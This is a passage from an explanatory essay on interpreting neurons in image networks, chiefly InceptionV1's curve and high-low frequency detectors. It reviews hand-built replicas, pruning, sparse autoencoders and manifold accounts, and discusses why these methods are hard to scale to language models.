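To check their understanding, the researchers also built curve detectors by hand. One of them chose the weights without looking at the original network's. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones, but they were less robust to differences in colour and texture.

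Building the detectors by hand is a much harder test than writing a plausible description, because a vague account of the algorithm wouldn't specify the weights. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but the original neurons may also do other things. The difference in robustness suggests that they contain something the hand-built version lacks. A memorised exception could be stored in their extra connections without affecting the comparison on drawn curves.

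In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raise a related objection to diagrams of such circuits. A diagram usually shows a few connections and ignores the rest, so they ask what justifies the choice of connections and how well the remaining circuit reproduces the original activations.

They tested this by removing connections that they estimated had little influence on a chosen unit, without retraining the network. One unit in AlexNet, an older image classifier, had 12,864 connections (small grids of weights) leading to it through the earlier layers. A circuit that kept only 13 of them produced activations that correlated highly with the original unit's on 2,000 images.

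This shows that a small diagram can describe some units well, but other units lost much more when Hamblin and colleagues pruned them as heavily. Correlation can also stay high when a circuit reproduces a unit's usual behaviour but leaves out the connections responsible for a rare exception.

### Gaps between the detectors

The family claim needs some qualification. When the team plotted the ten neurons' responses around the full circle of orientations, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Part of the explanation is that the layer also contains *double curve detectors*, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

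In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for detectors that don't correspond to single neurons. Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several gaps in that set. Gorton checked the features on drawn curves and on photographs from ten ranges of activation, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the strongest examples.

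One double curve detector separated mainly into three features. Two each detected a single curve, but the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on feature activity. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion but isn't conclusive, because the penalty itself influences how an autoencoder divides up the activations. Gorton presents the work as a very early report based on examples.

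These results also limit the purity claim, which may hold for the ten neurons but doesn't hold for every neuron in the layer that responds to curves.

### One continuous shape

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether the curve detectors are best described as a set of separate detectors. They looked for groups of directions in a network's activations instead of single directions, and they report that the curve detectors all read from one continuous *manifold*, a smooth shape in the space of activations on which nearby points represent similar curves.

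A circle is a simple example. A network could represent a curve's orientation θ with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A neuron that prefers orientation φ could then compute

max(0, cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ − 0.8),

which equals max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.8). It fires when the curve is within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten neurons with different values of φ would look like ten separate detectors, although they all read the same two numbers. (The shape that Fel and colleagues found is more complicated than this, with additional components that vary faster around the circle.)

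If this account is right, the network already represented the orientations of the detectors Gorton found, even though no individual neurons matched them. An autoencoder could divide the same continuous shape into more or fewer features. The dispute over coloured shapes raised the same issue.

The rule for 3b:379 still holds under this new description, since the neuron still fires on curves near its preferred orientation. But removing the network's information about curves of that orientation would probably require changing more than this one neuron.

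Researchers have also found curve detectors in other kinds of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the drawn-curve test to features in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. For each angle, it plots the highest activation across all patches and all images with a curve at that angle. This shows which orientations can activate a feature, but one unusually strong response can produce a high value, so the plot would hide the kind of fragility the team found in InceptionV1.

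### How precise the rule is

The description "detects curves" also leaves out that all these detectors respond more strongly when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team considered several explanations. The network could have learned this preference from its training images, since real curves such as wheels and clock faces often have spokes or markings. The preference might also help to detect fur, or it might just be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detectors.

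If spokes are the explanation, the neuron combines a rule about curves with a correlated feature, and a wheel with spokes would activate it more than the same rim without them. "Responds to evidence for a curve near this orientation, especially with short perpendicular lines" is less elegant than "detects curves", but it predicts more of what the neuron does.

### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a second, less intuitive family in InceptionV1. These fifteen neurons in layer 3a respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers in front of a blurred background.

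These neurons fire where the level of detail changes even within a single object, for example between the brushed metal of an MP3 player and its shiny screen, which is evidence against the explanation that they detect the edges of objects. Tests using drawn patterns with different levels of detail on each side confirmed that every neuron responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations.

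The weights support this description too. The strongest connections come from two groups of earlier neurons, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures, and every detector uses the same two groups. If the high-frequency group excites a detector on the left and inhibits it on the right, the low-frequency group does the reverse. There are some exceptions, including one contributing neuron that already detects contrasts between textures and doesn't fit fully into either group.

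The researchers found similar detectors in three other types of image network, at about the same depth, so the family is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the evidence for purity is weaker than for 3b:379. The photographs in the study are those that activated a neuron most strongly, so they show little about its weak activations.

### Later layers and language models

Curves are unusually easy to test because two numbers, orientation and curvature, describe a large part of how they vary. Testing is already harder one layer after 3b. Neuron 4a:406 seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has confusing responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Someone who tested it only on drawn curves might have called it polysemantic instead of recognizing that the proposed rule was wrong.

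Olah discusses a neuron in a still later layer that appears to detect dog heads. It might instead detect snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads. Feature visualisation suggests that it responds to a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement. To test this as thoroughly as the curve detectors were tested, a researcher would need images in which each part varied separately. To interpret the neuron's weights, they would also need an equally reliable account of the earlier neurons that detect the parts.

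Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. In the later talk, he says language models seem to have much more superposition than image models. He suspects that the features with their own neurons are the most important and common ones. If so, the curve detectors are not a representative sample, and the success in explaining them is weak evidence of how easily we could explain a typical unit.

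Text also lacks an obvious equivalent of rotating a curve by one degree. Arithmetic comes closest because its inputs can be laid out on a grid, but most properties of language can't be varied so systematically.

The amount of work is another obstacle. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Even at one month for every ten neurons, studying the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take 2,560 years. The researchers say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that a family's main function can usually be understood this way. But a first glance wouldn't have revealed the fragility, and is also unlikely to reveal memorised exceptions or rare second functions.
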